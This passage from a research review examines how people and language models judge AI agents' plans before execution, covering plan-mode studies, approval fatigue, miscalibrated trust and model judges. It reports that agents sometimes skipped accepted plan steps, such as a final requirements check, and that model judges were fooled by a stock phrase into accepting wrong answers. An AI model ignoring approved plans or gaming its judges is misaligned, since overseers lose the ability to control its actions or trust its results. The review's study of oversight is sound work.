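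In another question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. She makes four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and users must find how many three-point shots she makes per game. The preferred plan works with totals for all 15 games and divides at the end. The other plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 and 10 to leave 9 points, or three shots. Both methods are correct, but 30% of users got the answer right on the first try with the preferred plan, compared with 100% with the other.

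Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and agents with the least helpful plans, and found that most failures came from carrying out a correct step badly. One user miscounted the letters in "Jessica" and multiplied by six instead of seven. So helpfulness in this study largely means that a plan is easy for a person to follow, which matters less when an agent will do the work. But users were no better at choosing plans for an agent than for themselves. In 55.3% of maths questions and 49.0% of trivia questions, they preferred the plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent.

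Users could also write their own plans, but those who did were slower and less accurate than those who followed an AI plan. Even the worse AI plan in each pair often gave better results than the users' own. However, these users chose to write their own plans, so they may have been unusually confident, or may have done it on questions where the AI's plan confused them. If the comparison is sound, they were much like the novice in the opening calculation, who benefits from receiving the agent's plan but gains almost nothing from judging it.

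### Deciding whether to trust one plan

A principal more often sees a single plan and has to decide whether it is good enough. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. In three of the tasks, the agent's plan was flawed:

- The user wants to buy euros and also sell dollars. The plan puts both transactions in one main step, but the agent can perform only one action per main step, so it never sells the dollars.
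- The user wants to pay off a credit card and gives only its last five digits. The plan has no step for finding the full number.
- The user wants to book a television repair. The plan ends by notifying the user, which isn't among the agent's available actions, so the agent sends the repair request a second time.

The plans for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were sound. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to use them as they were. In each half, some participants could correct the agent's actions while it worked, which made four groups. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

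The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. They defined *calibrated trust* as the share of people who trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. The third column below combines the published rates of the two groups that couldn't edit.

| Task | Calibrated trust in the four groups | Share who trusted the unedited plan | Quality before editing | Average quality in the groups that could edit |
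| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 0.11–0.27 | 84% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Credit card (flawed) | 0.11–0.21 | 84% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Television repair (flawed) | 0.03–0.10 | 94% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarms (sound) | 0.80–0.97 | 95% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights (sound) | 0.82–0.90 | 86% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Trip to Japan (sound) | 0.75–0.85 | 81% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Calibrated trust was between 0.03 and 0.27 for the flawed plans and between 0.75 and 0.97 for the sound ones. Someone who approved every plan without reading it would also do well on the sound ones, so the high scores there don't prove that people could recognise a sound plan.

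The people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the flawed and the sound ones. Rejecting about 13% of the plans at random would have produced the same result. This suggests that they were generally ready to accept plans, with no sign that they could tell flawed plans from sound ones.

Judged only by their decisions, these people would look much like careful reviewers of a good agent, with many approvals and an occasional rejection. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, warns that a record of accept and reject decisions isn't evidence that the reviewer told good work from bad. Checking that requires knowing which plans were flawed.

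The test was arguably unfair to the participants, because the flaw in the currency plan depends on a rule about how this agent turns steps into actions. A tutorial explained the rule, but the plan would look complete to anyone who forgot it. The ratings also didn't always match the results. When nobody could intervene, the agent completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan. It succeeded only 6% of the time on the Japan trip task, because it tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

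People's trust also seemed poorly matched to whether the plans worked. In the group that couldn't intervene at all, 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and 87% trusted the flight plan, which worked 98% of the time. Trust correlated more strongly with how risky people thought a task was (−0.29) than with the quality of the plan (0.06).

Editing helped with the worst plan, which people could fix by splitting the currency step in two. Some did, and the task succeeded in 10% to 13% of cases, compared with none when people couldn't edit. But editing lowered the average quality of all three sound plans. The alarm task's success rate fell from about 92% to just under 80%. Quality also fell on the television repair, although people only needed to delete the last step.

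People who could edit felt less confident about the plans, but their trust was no better calibrated. They also found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating. They may have taken the invitation to edit as a hint that the plans had errors, without knowing where they were.

Correcting the agent during the work was more useful on the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. People could compare a specific itinerary with the request instead of predicting from the plan what the agent would do, though most still missed the mismatch between the itinerary and the request.

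### When people do notice flaws

People did much better when they were given all the information they needed to judge a plan. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Participants accepted or rejected each plan and could earn a bonus for correct verdicts. They correctly judged 76% of the plans written by GPT-4o, half of which were wrong, and accepted 88% of the plans from a conventional planning program, all of which were correct.

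The published averages don't separate flawed GPT-4o plans from sound ones. If people also accepted 88% of the sound ones, they caught about 64% of the flawed ones, since the 76% average is halfway between those figures. This rough estimate from a small study is far above the 13% caught in the everyday tasks. The robot problems come with a complete domain model, so a person can track where each ball is and check every step, much as a validator does. The bonus may also have encouraged people to check, whereas He and colleagues paid extra for good plans and correct results, not for correct verdicts.

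Chen and colleagues also tested giving people explanations. Correct verdicts rose from 76% to 88%, but the explanations included whether the plan was correct, so people were partly reading the answer. In another version, people chose a point in the plan and GPT-4o rewrote everything from there. Correct verdicts fell to 69%, though the drop could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the revised plan too much because they assumed the revision had fixed it.

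Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review five GPT-4o plans for office writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and improving meeting minutes. Each plan came with a draft based on it. The researchers put a wrong step in one plan, left a necessary step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. Participants wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the flaw or correctly reported none.

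The feedback was less accurate for the flawed plans than for the sound ones, which again fits a tendency to accept plans. Participants did poorly even though each flaw also appeared in the draft, giving them a second chance to notice it. In separate interviews with 12 people, five focused on the draft first and four started with the plan. A principal in plan mode has no draft, so the results may not apply exactly.

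In the same experiment, some people had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan before giving their verdict. Others had to identify the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. People missed fewer flaws when asked about assumptions than when asked about failure, but neither group clearly differed from people who answered no question.

Even the difference between the two questions is uncertain. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks gives the opposite result, with 33% accuracy for the assumptions question and 58% for the other. It also reverses the difference between flawed and sound plans. Coding the model's outcome backwards would explain both reversals, but the paper doesn't mention that possibility.

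Asking people how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing whether they catch known flaws. In a coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although they caught far more defects in some tasks than in others. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

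### A direct test of writing against judging

Planorama mostly asked people to choose between two workable plans. Someone who can't rank two sound plans may still be able to spot a broken one. The study's attention checks included pairs in which one plan was clearly wrong, and only seven people failed any of the checks. But users missed some subtler faults. In one maths question, every user preferred a tidy plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary last step.

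The everyday tasks included only three broken plans, whose flaws depended heavily on how one agent worked. The plans in all four experiments also came from models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models may write fewer flawed plans, but it is unclear whether people would find the remaining flaws easier or harder to spot.

More importantly for the dispute over the specification burden, neither of the two main experiments compared the same people writing and judging plans under equal conditions. The Planorama users who wrote plans had chosen to write them, and the people who edited the agent's plans didn't write any from scratch.

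A fairer comparison could have each person write some plans and judge others. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs, used a similar method, with 22 people each doing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent.

A study comparing judging with planning would need pairs of tasks that contain the same trap in different settings. One could be the charity's migration, with its separate table of refusals, and the other a clinic moving its appointments, with a separate list of patients who don't want text messages. Each participant would write a plan for one task and judge an agent's plan for the other, with the same background documents and amount of time. Nobody should judge a plan for the task they have just planned, because writing would already have made them think about it.

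Some of the agent's plans should be sound and others should have a single flaw, with the flaws covering all six checks. Judges should have to name the flaw, since otherwise people who reject every plan would look skilled.

The most informative result would be whether people who fall into a trap as writers notice it as judges. Suppose 100 people take part, and 60 of them leave the separate list out of their own plan. These invented figures show three possible results when the agent's plan leaves it out too:

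| Number who notice the gap in the agent's plan | Judging takes the same knowledge | Judging takes less knowledge | Judging is harder than writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of the 60 who left the list out of their own plan | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| Of the 40 who included it | 38 | 38 | 15 |

The last column is what one would expect if people, like the mechanics who saw the incomplete fault tree, overlook gaps they wouldn't have left themselves.

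People might also forget the list in one setting and remember it in the other by luck. To measure this, another group should write plans for both tasks. If 20 of every 60 people who forget the list the first time include it the second time, then 20 of 60 people noticing that it is missing when they judge a plan would not be evidence that judging is easier.

Since researchers can't randomly assign years of experience, they can instead give a random half of participants a page describing the old system. If the page greatly improved both writing and judging, that would suggest both depend on the same local facts. If it helped writers much more than judges, judging would seem to need less of that knowledge, provided that judges without the page already did well.

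A study of 22 people would be too small to estimate how often people who fall into a trap notice it as judges. If 60% of them fell into the trap, the estimate would rest on about 13 people, and a result of 30% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take more than 300 people who fell into the trap, or over 500 participants in total. Giving each participant several traps would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

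## How software developers review the plans of coding agents

Most people in those experiments judged plans for puzzles, errands or office tasks. Software developers review agents' plans as part of their jobs and know software well. If judging a plan mainly takes domain knowledge, developers should be good at judging these plans.

### From request to code

Plan mode works similarly in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three widely used coding agents. Felder and colleagues give the example of a feature that needs a new on-screen component. The agent first explores the code without changing it. It reads the files around where the component belongs, looks at how neighbouring components work, and runs commands to trace how data moves between the screen and the server. Then it writes a plan of which files it will change and how. The developer reads the plan and asks for revisions in the chat or,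 in some tools, edits the text directly. The plan may go through several versions before the developer accepts one and the agent starts changing the code.

The agent uses the accepted plan as its instructions, so the plan contains file names, commands and other details that the agent needs but the developer may not. Any mistake the developer misses becomes part of those instructions. In some tools, such as GitHub Spec Kit and Kiro, the agent writes a specification, then a technical plan, then a task list, and the developer reviews each document before the agent writes the next.

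### How closely developers read plans

Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their review time or let plans through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result.

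Reviewing the plan lightly can be sensible if the developer will read the code anyway and can easily discard it, because a missed flaw in the plan then does little harm. But another practitioner barely reviewed the code because they had already seen the plan. If developers with these two habits work together, each may rely on a check that the other hasn't made.

Frequent requests for approval can also make people less attentive. One practitioner said that an agent's repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls this *approval fatigue* and argues that an approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would.

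Programming expertise isn't always enough, though. A junior member of the team whose wiki ruled out the connection might have spotted the problem at once, while an excellent programmer from elsewhere could have read the plan several times and found nothing wrong.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned with it and reviewed its output, but seldom watched it work. Planning with the agent often meant writing part of the plan. When one developer's agent kept misunderstanding the task, the developer wrote the crucial piece of code and left the rest to the agent. Others divided the task into small parts that they could test separately.

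So the good results experienced developers get from plan mode may be partly due to the parts they wrote themselves. The charity's director couldn't fix a weak migration plan this way. Even experts found it hard to know how much to specify. One described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent would build only that, though a good solution would also let the user set how long to stop.

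Some developers trusted the agent more when they knew less about the technology involved. One said that with an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked fine. Anyone who doubts that judging is easy would expect developers to miss flaws in such cases, but the interviews can't show how many they missed. A third developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, though both agents could lack the same fact.

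Developers also approve individual actions, such as running a command or opening a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about these approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other users. This difference could easily be due to chance.

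Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. However, these figures are self-reported, and approving a harmless command without close review may be reasonable.

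In the survey, 34% of developers gave agents a lot of autonomy in planning, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53% for testing. Developers may pay more attention to plans than to single actions, but the survey had no question about how carefully they read plans. Those who gave agents more freedom to plan also approved actions without close review more often, for each of the seven types of action. They don't appear to make up for looser control of the plan by checking the actions more carefully.

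### A plan format that exposes assumptions

Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint, an add-on for a code editor, to direct a reviewer's limited attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. A Waypoint plan begins with the intended result, what the plan excludes, which sources the agent inspected and which it couldn't reach. It then lists the important assumptions and marks each as one of the following:

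- something the agent observed in the code, with the file named
- a claim from a named outside source
- something a later check will test
- an assertion without support

If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent must either link that assumption to a later check or state what happens if it is false. The plan also gives the reasons for important decisions and the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with specific tests or with questions that only a person can answer. Technical details stay collapsed until the reader opens them.

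In the charity's plan, one entry might read "This plan assumes, without evidence, that each donor number belongs to one person. If that is false, some gifts will be credited to the wrong donors." The director could see a reason to ask a long-serving colleague about this without understanding how databases link records. Likewise, if the developer had seen a note that the agent hadn't read the network team's wiki, the developer would have known whom to ask.

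The format depends on the agent recognising its own assumptions. Before showing the plan, the agent rereads it for any assumptions it used but didn't list. The agent could still miss the assumption that "donors and gifts" covers everything worth moving. The reviewer might then be more confident because the list looks thorough, much as people who saw an incomplete fault tree failed to allow for its missing branches.

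Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint with 16 developers who were new to the code of Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature for recovering deleted bookmarks and another for arranging and pinning bookmarks in a list. They used Waypoint for one feature and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. They reviewed and revised each plan until they thought an agent could carry it out reliably without further help.

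Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with ordinary plan mode, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The researchers split participants' comments and edits into individual interventions and counted 83 with Waypoint and 54 without:

| Purpose of the intervention | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
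| Correct or add required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Constrain how the agent implements something | 6 | 7 |
| Ask for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Ask for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Change the presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Steer the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Endorse part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

The interventions in the first three rows are the most likely to affect the finished software. There were 41 of these with Waypoint and 20 without, or roughly one every seven minutes in both cases. So the format may have helped mainly by getting people to spend longer on the plan. It may also have kept them reading by giving them more to respond to, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

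More interventions don't necessarily mean people caught more flaws. The agents wrote the plans during the sessions, and nobody had planted known errors in them. Some interventions added a preference, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days, without correcting a mistake. Seven of the 32 sessions had no interventions.

Participants rated their willingness to let the agent carry out a plan without further changes at 3.88 out of 5 for Waypoint plans and 3.38 for ordinary ones. They also felt better able to judge the assumptions in Waypoint plans, and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a short quiz didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of plan.

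The quiz is weak evidence that their understanding stayed the same, because it had only three questions and two were about the existing code. Still, the results don't show that the extra confidence was justified.

### Why the software passed its tests without a plan

After the sessions, agents implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help. Every implementation passed all the tests of the requirements in the feature requests. The researchers also had agents build the features 16 times without a plan, and those versions passed too.

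In all 16 runs, the agents met the tested requirements for these two clearly described features without anyone reviewing a plan, so review couldn't have raised the pass rate. But agents without a plan might still fail occasionally. Even if they failed 17% of the time, they would pass 16 independent attempts in a row about once in 20 tries. The runs are even weaker evidence about other jobs, because they covered only two features in one program.

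The tests also missed some serious problems. They covered the database and the server but not the user interface. One agent finished the server side but never made the planned changes to the web and mobile apps. Its code failed an automatic check for inconsistent data types, yet passed every test of the requested feature.

The tests also did not cover everything that participants wanted. One participant asked for the trash screen to show how many days remained before each bookmark disappeared, and the agent built this. The original request gave no particular reason to include it. Plan review can therefore help people specify what they want by giving them a proposal to react to. That takes less expertise than finding a technical flaw and may be one of the more useful things a novice can do in plan mode.

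The experiment didn't test the problem described in the interviews, where an important fact is in another team's wiki or a colleague's memory. The agents had the full code of a self-contained program and clear descriptions of both features. Review might matter more when the principal knows something that the agent can't look up.

Waypoint adds about ten minutes of review per plan. If a missed flaw wastes 40 hours, as in the opening calculation, the extra review would save as much time as it takes by preventing one such failure in about 245 plans. Sixteen plans per condition are too few to show whether it does. Agents also took longer to implement Waypoint plans, at 21.7 minutes instead of 15.0, and each run cost $4.15 instead of $3.29.

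### What an 82% approval rate measures

In 2024, Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking program Jira, tested a coding system called HULA with its own engineers. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. An engineer picks a task, and the agent proposes which files to change and how. The engineer can edit this plan or ask for another. Once the engineer approves the plan, the agent writes the code, which the engineer can submit as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues review before merging it into the main code.

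| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer asks for a plan | 663 | |
| Agent produces a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approves the plan | 433 | 82% |
| Agent produces code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer submits a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues' review ends in a merge | 56 | 59% |

Engineers approved 82% of the plans, but only about 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. The other plans may still have been good, since the agent may have written poor code from them. But approval can't have meant that the engineer expected to use the code. It only started the coding stage, so a curious engineer could approve a plan with little effort and throw the code away.

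As with the everyday tasks, the approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers could tell sound plans from flawed ones. If 82 of 100 plans are sound, a perfect reviewer approves only those 82. If only 41 are sound, a reviewer who approves all of them and 41 of the 59 flawed ones also reaches 82%. Since engineers could edit plans before approving them, the rate also includes plans that needed repair.

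Other results suggest that many of the plans were flawed. In a survey of 109 people who had used HULA to generate code, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task. Before the trial, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had tested HULA on 369 completed Atlassian tasks, without letting anyone correct its plans. On average, it found only 30% of the files that engineers had changed. Some tasks can be solved by changing different files, but a gap that large suggests that HULA missed many files it needed to change.

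HULA had found 86% of the right files on a public set of programming problems, whose descriptions were typically about four times as long as Atlassian's. The researchers note that Atlassian's teams often share information in meetings and chats instead of writing it into the task. An engineer who attended those meetings may notice a missing file more easily than an equally good programmer who only reads the description.

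Atlassian later expanded its use of the system. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports a total of about 900 merged pull requests. These merges are evidence that engineers found some of the system's code useful, but not that reviewing the plans improved the code.

### When the plan is poor or the agent ignores it

Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues trusted agents to follow their plans, which let them spend less time reviewing the code. In the Karakeep experiment, that trust would often have been misplaced. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that participants added to their plans and found that the agents fulfilled 31 of 33 with Waypoint but only 11 of 18 with ordinary plan mode. Six of the seven failures in ordinary plan mode involved planned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. For example, the last step of one plan was to compare the finished work against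 every requirement, but the agent skipped it.

Waypoint's better record may have causes other than better plans or more careful review. Its agents were also told to record evidence that they had met each testable criterion. The requests differed between the two groups too, so some may have been easier to fulfil.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix problems in real software. They used four language models and varied the plan in the agent's standing instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it and check the fix. With this plan, the models solved between 38% and 65% of the problems in the main set, and all four did worse without a plan.

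Liu and colleagues concluded that an incomplete plan was generally worse than no plan. Two of the models often reproduced the bug when they had no plan, but did so less consistently when they had a plan that left out only the reproduction step. Leaving a step out of a plan can apparently discourage an agent from doing something useful that it would otherwise have done.

The size of the effect varied between models, and not all of it came from poor planning. When the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug, one model often wrote its commands in the wrong format and couldn't continue. Another model did only slightly worse when the plan omitted the final check, a step it often skipped anyway.

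One model solved fewer problems when the plan told it to run the software's existing tests at the beginning and end. Liu and colleagues think the long test output distracted it from finding the bug. A reviewer who adds a sensible precaution could therefore make the result worse, as some people did when they edited sound plans for everyday tasks.

Agents sometimes departed from the plan for good reasons. One tended to skip reproducing the bug on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Another kept reproducing bugs before fixing them, even when the plan put the fix first. Reminding agents of the standard plan every five steps helped them solve more problems, so some of their other departures were probably lapses.

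These were general routines used for every bug, and nobody reviewed them before each job. The models were also older or smaller than the ones that built the Karakeep features without a plan. The charity's migration plan is specific to one job, but a gap in it could have a similar effect. An agent asked to "move the donor records" might look through the whole database and find the list of people who refused mailings. Once the director has approved a plan to export "the tables of donors and gifts", the agent has less reason to look through the other tables.

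## How well language models judge plans

A principal who can't judge a plan could ask a second language model to judge it, or ask the agent to check its own plan. Either would lower the specification burden if models judge plans better than they write them. In Planorama, GPT-4o had to predict which plan would help a person more, and it was right only 57.5% of the time. Researchers have more often tested instead whether models can tell a valid plan from an invalid one.

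### GPT-4 as its own critic

The early results, from 2023 and 2024, are for GPT-4, which is now long out of date. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested it on 100 problems in Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 wrote a plan and was then prompted separately to say whether the plan was valid and, if not, what was wrong. It kept revising in response to its own criticism until it approved a plan or had made 15 attempts.

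GPT-4 solved 55 of the problems when it reviewed its own plans and could try again, compared with 40 when it had one attempt and no review. It solved 88 when the exact validator VAL judged the plans instead.

GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid, or 84%. This overstates how often it would approve an invalid plan picked at random, because the process stopped as soon as it approved a plan. The 100 problems took about 348 plans, so GPT-4 rejected about 248 before the final ones. If those were all invalid, it approved only about 13% of the invalid plans it judged. But a principal would see only the final plan, and 38 of the 92 final plans that GPT-4 approved were invalid.

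Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added the Game of 24, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. They also added Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the names of the actions and conditions.

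| Problem | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 judging | Solved with an exact checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 accepted few wrong answers in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld because it rejected nearly every answer. A simple program can check a colouring in one pass through the connections, but this check can evidently be hard for a language model, since GPT-4 often described connections that didn't exist.

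Stopping at a correct answer mattered more than the content of the criticism. Stechly and colleagues asked a language model the same question up to 25 times, without feedback, until the exact checker accepted an answer. This solved more problems than 15 rounds with feedback in every case except ordinary Blocksworld.

### Letting an exact checker decide

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed having other programs decide whether to accept a language model's plan. In an *LLM-Modulo* system, a language model proposes a plan and critics examine it. *Hard* critics check correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold or the schedule fits. *Soft* critics check things like style and preferences, and can be language models. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the model for another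 attempt. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic has accepted it.

The checker needs a domain model. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model draft its actions, preconditions and effects, which human experts then correct and approve once per domain. For each new problem, the user helps fill in missing parts of the goal, but nobody has to review every attempted plan. In a travel-planning test, the language model, under light human supervision, also listed the kinds of critic the system needed.

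With this arrangement, the expert approves the domain model instead of judging plans. That could suit a delivery company that plans thousands of routes under the same rules, but not a one-off job like the charity's migration.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models usually wrote formal planning descriptions with valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions had the right meaning on one benchmark.

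### Newer models on formal plans

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models could neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. Newer models do both well on formal problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 newly generated problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-5 solved 205, while the best conventional planner solved 234 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

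Models have improved at judging too. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues had models label plans valid or invalid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time and GPT-4o 80.4%. Calculations from the published rates show that GPT-5 approved about 0.5% of the invalid plans and rejected about 0.4% of the valid ones, while GPT-4o approved about 3% of the invalid plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones.

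Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description for an exact checker, much as an LLM-Modulo system might. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.9%, even excluding the 6.9% of cases where the translation was unusable. Translation apparently introduced more errors than the exact checker removed. Some of GPT-5's descriptions passed the check without fully reflecting the intent of the original plan.

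GPT-5 succeeded at writing plans 57% of the time and judged them with 99.6% accuracy, but the two figures aren't comparable because the problems it had to solve were much harder. They included Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, while the plans it judged came from PlanBench, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most five.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison because the same model wrote and judged plans for the same problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of Blocksworld problems at the first attempt. With up to ten rounds of self-review, each decided by a vote of five reviews, it solved 89.3%. Replacing the self-review with an exact validator raised this only slightly, to 91.5%.

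The instructions made much of the difference. The model had to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they held and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of these instructions on a harder set of problems, using a single review per round:

| What the review prompt contained | Problems solved after up to ten rounds |
| --- | --- |
| The rules of Blocksworld and the procedure for checking each action | 79.5% |
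| The procedure without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| A general request to reason about the plan | 57.5% |

The model solved about 56% before any review, so the general request added almost nothing. A principal who asks a model "Is this plan any good?" may get much less help than one who asks it to state what is true after every step. Removing the rules made the results only slightly worse, perhaps because the model knew Blocksworld from its training, but it wouldn't know how the charity's database works.

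### Missing steps and impossible goals

Following a plan step by step doesn't reveal every omission. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that two separate abilities best explained how models answered 1,040 planning questions. The first is working out whether an action is possible, what follows from it and whether a plan is valid. The second is identifying which situations are reachable and which *landmarks*, or intermediate facts, must hold at some point in every successful plan.

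One statistical model assumes that a right answer requires two abilities, and multiplies the chances of success on each. If these are 90% and 30%, the language model answers correctly 27% of the time, and perfecting the first ability raises that to only 30%.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. This matters for coverage, because a judge that knows what any successful plan must achieve can check the proposed plan against it. Huang and colleagues tested fairly small models, with up to 27 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better.

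They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' internal activity whether an answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. Like the mechanics with the incomplete fault tree, the models seemed to have useful information that they didn't use in their judgements.

Judging plans includes recognising when no plan can work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among its 50. Across four models, some of them older, the systems recognised impossible tasks in under 10% of episodes. They almost never called a possible task impossible, so their usual error was to keep planning. Adding a critic to the basic agent didn't improve its results. If a supplier's three-week delay made a charity's deadline impossible to meet,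 a similar agent might well produce a confident plan anyway.

### When verifying is easier for a model

There are theoretical reasons to expect a generation–verification gap in models. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares writing an answer to building a chain of deductions, and judging an answer to checking each link in the chain.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related theorem about models that score answers by the probability they assign to them. Such a model can learn to rank right answers above wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by at most a constant factor. So a model that almost never finds the right answer can still learn to recognise it. This supports the view that judging and producing don't require exactly the same ability, at least when training includes examples of right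 and wrong answers.

The gap between judging and producing is less dependable for facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no gap for a model on factual questions, and another in which models were better at generating than at verifying. It suggests that the first result may reflect how well models know widely covered facts. A plan depends on both deductions and facts. For example, a model can deduce that deleting the old records prevents a later comparison with them, but it can't deduce whether each donor number belongs to one person.

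Model judges can also be too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one judge of maths answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Some specialised judges are too strict, including one that accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Irrelevant text can also fool a judge. With a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. A system trained with such a judge may learn such tricks instead of learning to write better plans.

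A model may judge the same plan differently each time, even when nobody is trying to trick it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 plans three times. The share it rated successful varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 points on meeting planning.

### How automated scores for decompositions work

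Some systems grade a decomposition on several qualities instead of calling it valid or invalid. *Coverage* is the share of necessary steps it includes. *Granularity* is whether each subtask is a single manageable operation, and *redundancy* is how much the subtasks repeat one another. *Consistency* is whether the subtasks fit the request and one another.

Each score needs something to compare the decomposition with. *GNNVerifier* (2026) describes one method that asks a language model whether the subtasks match the user's request, and another that compares the links between steps with a specification of valid dependencies. The second is more objective, but somebody has to supply the specification. A coverage score likewise needs a list of required steps. If a model writes that list for the charity's migration and forgets the refusals, a plan that also omits the refusals can score 100%.

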